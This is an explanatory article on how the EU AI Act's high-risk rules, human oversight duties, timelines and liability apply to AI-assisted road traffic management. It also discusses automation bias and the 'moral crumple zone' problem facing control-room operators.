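The Act singles out automation bias in systems that give people information or recommendations, so its oversight measures are still needed when an operator must approve each recommendation. But it requires only that people be able to remain aware of the bias. Awareness may not help much, since most of the students Bahner and colleagues warned still followed a wrong diagnosis. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that operators must catch.

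Stopping a traffic system safely also takes some planning. If an operator turned off variable speed limits while a queue was growing, the signs would go blank and approaching drivers would get no warning. Freezing the signs would keep the warning but might leave a low limit in place for hours after the queue had gone. The supplier and the city need to agree on a fallback before anyone stops the system.

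### Which traffic tools are high-risk?

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's introductory text describes these components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function.

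Software must also meet the Act's definition of AI, which covers systems that infer how to produce an output. The Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. These tests give the following results for three common tools.

| Tool | Likely classification | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion forecast used to plan signals or staffing | Not high-risk | Using it to warn drivers of a queue ahead |
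| Diversion recommended to save time | Probably not high-risk, but arguable | Using it to keep traffic away from a flood or a tunnel fire |
| Speed limit that AI lowers automatically before a queue | High-risk | Using only fixed rules written by people |

A wrong congestion forecast usually causes delay, which does not endanger anyone by itself. But if the forecast switches on a sign that warns of stationary traffic, it has a safety function, because drivers may depend on the sign to brake in time.

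The diversion is the hardest case. A critic can argue that it meets the broader definition of a safety component, because a bad plan could send lorries past a school or block an ambulance route. The supplier can reply that an operator checks every plan, but human approval doesn't settle the question, since high-risk systems under the Act can include ones that make recommendations. The supplier's better argument is that the tool falls outside the narrower description, because its purpose is to shorten journeys and it does not directly protect anyone.

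The automatic speed limit has the clearest safety function, but it may fall outside the Act if it uses simple technology. According to the Federal Highway Administration's 2024 slides, variable speed limits are rule-based in practice. If a detector is stuck, a fixed rule can leave the limit at 70 mph just before a queue, which is as dangerous as the same mistake by a learned model. A city that wants to protect drivers should therefore apply similar checks to both.

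The Act also exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The supplier must document why the exemption applies. A forecast that an operator considers along with other evidence might qualify, but software that changes speed limits by itself probably would not. The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples, which should help with borderline cases such as diversions.

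### When the rules apply

The Act's duties for listed high-risk uses, including road traffic, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027. On that timetable, these duties do not yet bind traffic centres in December 2026. The same negotiations covered other parts of the Act, so a city drafting a contract should check the consolidated text.

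As adopted, the Act gives suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply if the system was already on the market when the duties began. A significant change to the system's design makes the duties apply sooner. A city that buys traffic software in early 2027 could therefore use it for more than three years before having to comply, unless its contract required more.

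### What the supplier owes and what the city owes

The Act divides the work between the provider, usually the supplier, and the deployer, here the city or highway agency using the system.

| | Supplier | City |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Explain the system's accuracy, limits and known risks | Follow the instructions |
| People | Build in ways to understand, override and stop the system | Assign competent, trained staff with authority and support |
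| Data | Check the quality of training and test data | Make sure the input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Logs | Make the system record relevant events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Monitoring | Track performance after the sale and correct faults | Watch for problems, tell the supplier and suspend use if there is a serious risk |

Both must also report serious incidents. The Act exempts road-traffic deployers from the fundamental rights impact assessment that it requires of public bodies using most other high-risk systems.

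Suppose the system is high-risk and an operator approves a diversion into a street closed for roadworks. If the city failed to update its roadworks list, the city is mainly at fault for its input data. If the list was correct but the software didn't use it, and the supplier didn't mention this in the instructions, the supplier is mainly at fault. If the software displayed a warning but the city gave the operator 20 seconds to handle the plan along with two phone calls, the city may have failed to support her properly. All three failures could occur together.

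A city also takes on the supplier's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes the purpose of other software so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a city might buy a forecast intended for planning staff shifts and connect it to automatic speed limits. The city would then take on the supplier's duties, because the supplier never designed or tested the forecast for that use.

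Several authorities may share one system. According to Robinson and colleagues, a coordinator in Dallas approves or rejects each response plan, and the agencies involved then report their own decisions and readiness. Robinson and colleagues recommend documenting everyone's responsibilities. Otherwise, each agency might assume that another had checked a parallel street.

Six months of logs may not be enough to show whether operators trust the system too much. Robinson and colleagues report that the Dallas and San Diego systems each averaged one to five response plans a week, or 26 to 130 in six months. If 5 per cent of those were bad, the logs would contain about one to seven bad plans. The Act's general rules on logging don't specifically require a record of whether the operator opened a camera before approving a plan. A city that wants this record should ask for it in the contract and keep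 it for several years.

Liability law, rather than these duties, determines who pays after a crash. A separate EU directive treats software as a product and requires member states to apply its rules to products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury and damage to property, but drivers who only lost time because of a bad diversion would have no claim under it.

### Is the human reviewer there to take the blame?

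The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that a person with little control over an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". The person takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. This could easily happen to a traffic operator. The log records that she approved a rerouting plan, but it may not record the other alerts on her screen, the camera that was out of service or the supplier's untested assumption about driver compliance.

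Software that acts unless the operator vetoes it makes this worse. If a plan starts after 60 seconds and checking it takes two minutes, the operator can't finish the check in time. An investigator may still conclude that the operator had the chance to stop the plan.

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight. He concluded that people often cannot do the checking these policies rely on, and that the policies can make flawed software look acceptable. He proposed that an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before it adopts the software.

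Defenders of human review can reply that it is meaningful if the reviewer has authority, time and information. The AI Act partly supports them, because it places duties on the supplier and the city rather than on the individual operator, and requires the city to give her authority and support. In a control room, authority means she can reject a plan without justifying the rejection to a manager who wants a high acceptance rate. Time means she has long enough to check the plan before it takes effect, or the room has enough staff. Information means she has a source other than the detectors behind the recommendation.

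These conditions are necessary, but they may not be sufficient. Operators in the Georgia Tech simulator rarely caught subtle errors in sign messages. It would be fairer, and probably safer, to make the supplier check automatically for closed streets and contradictory signs, and to make managers answer for staffing. Operators would then be responsible for errors they had a realistic chance of catching, such as a plan for the northbound carriageway when the camera beside it shows the lorry heading south.
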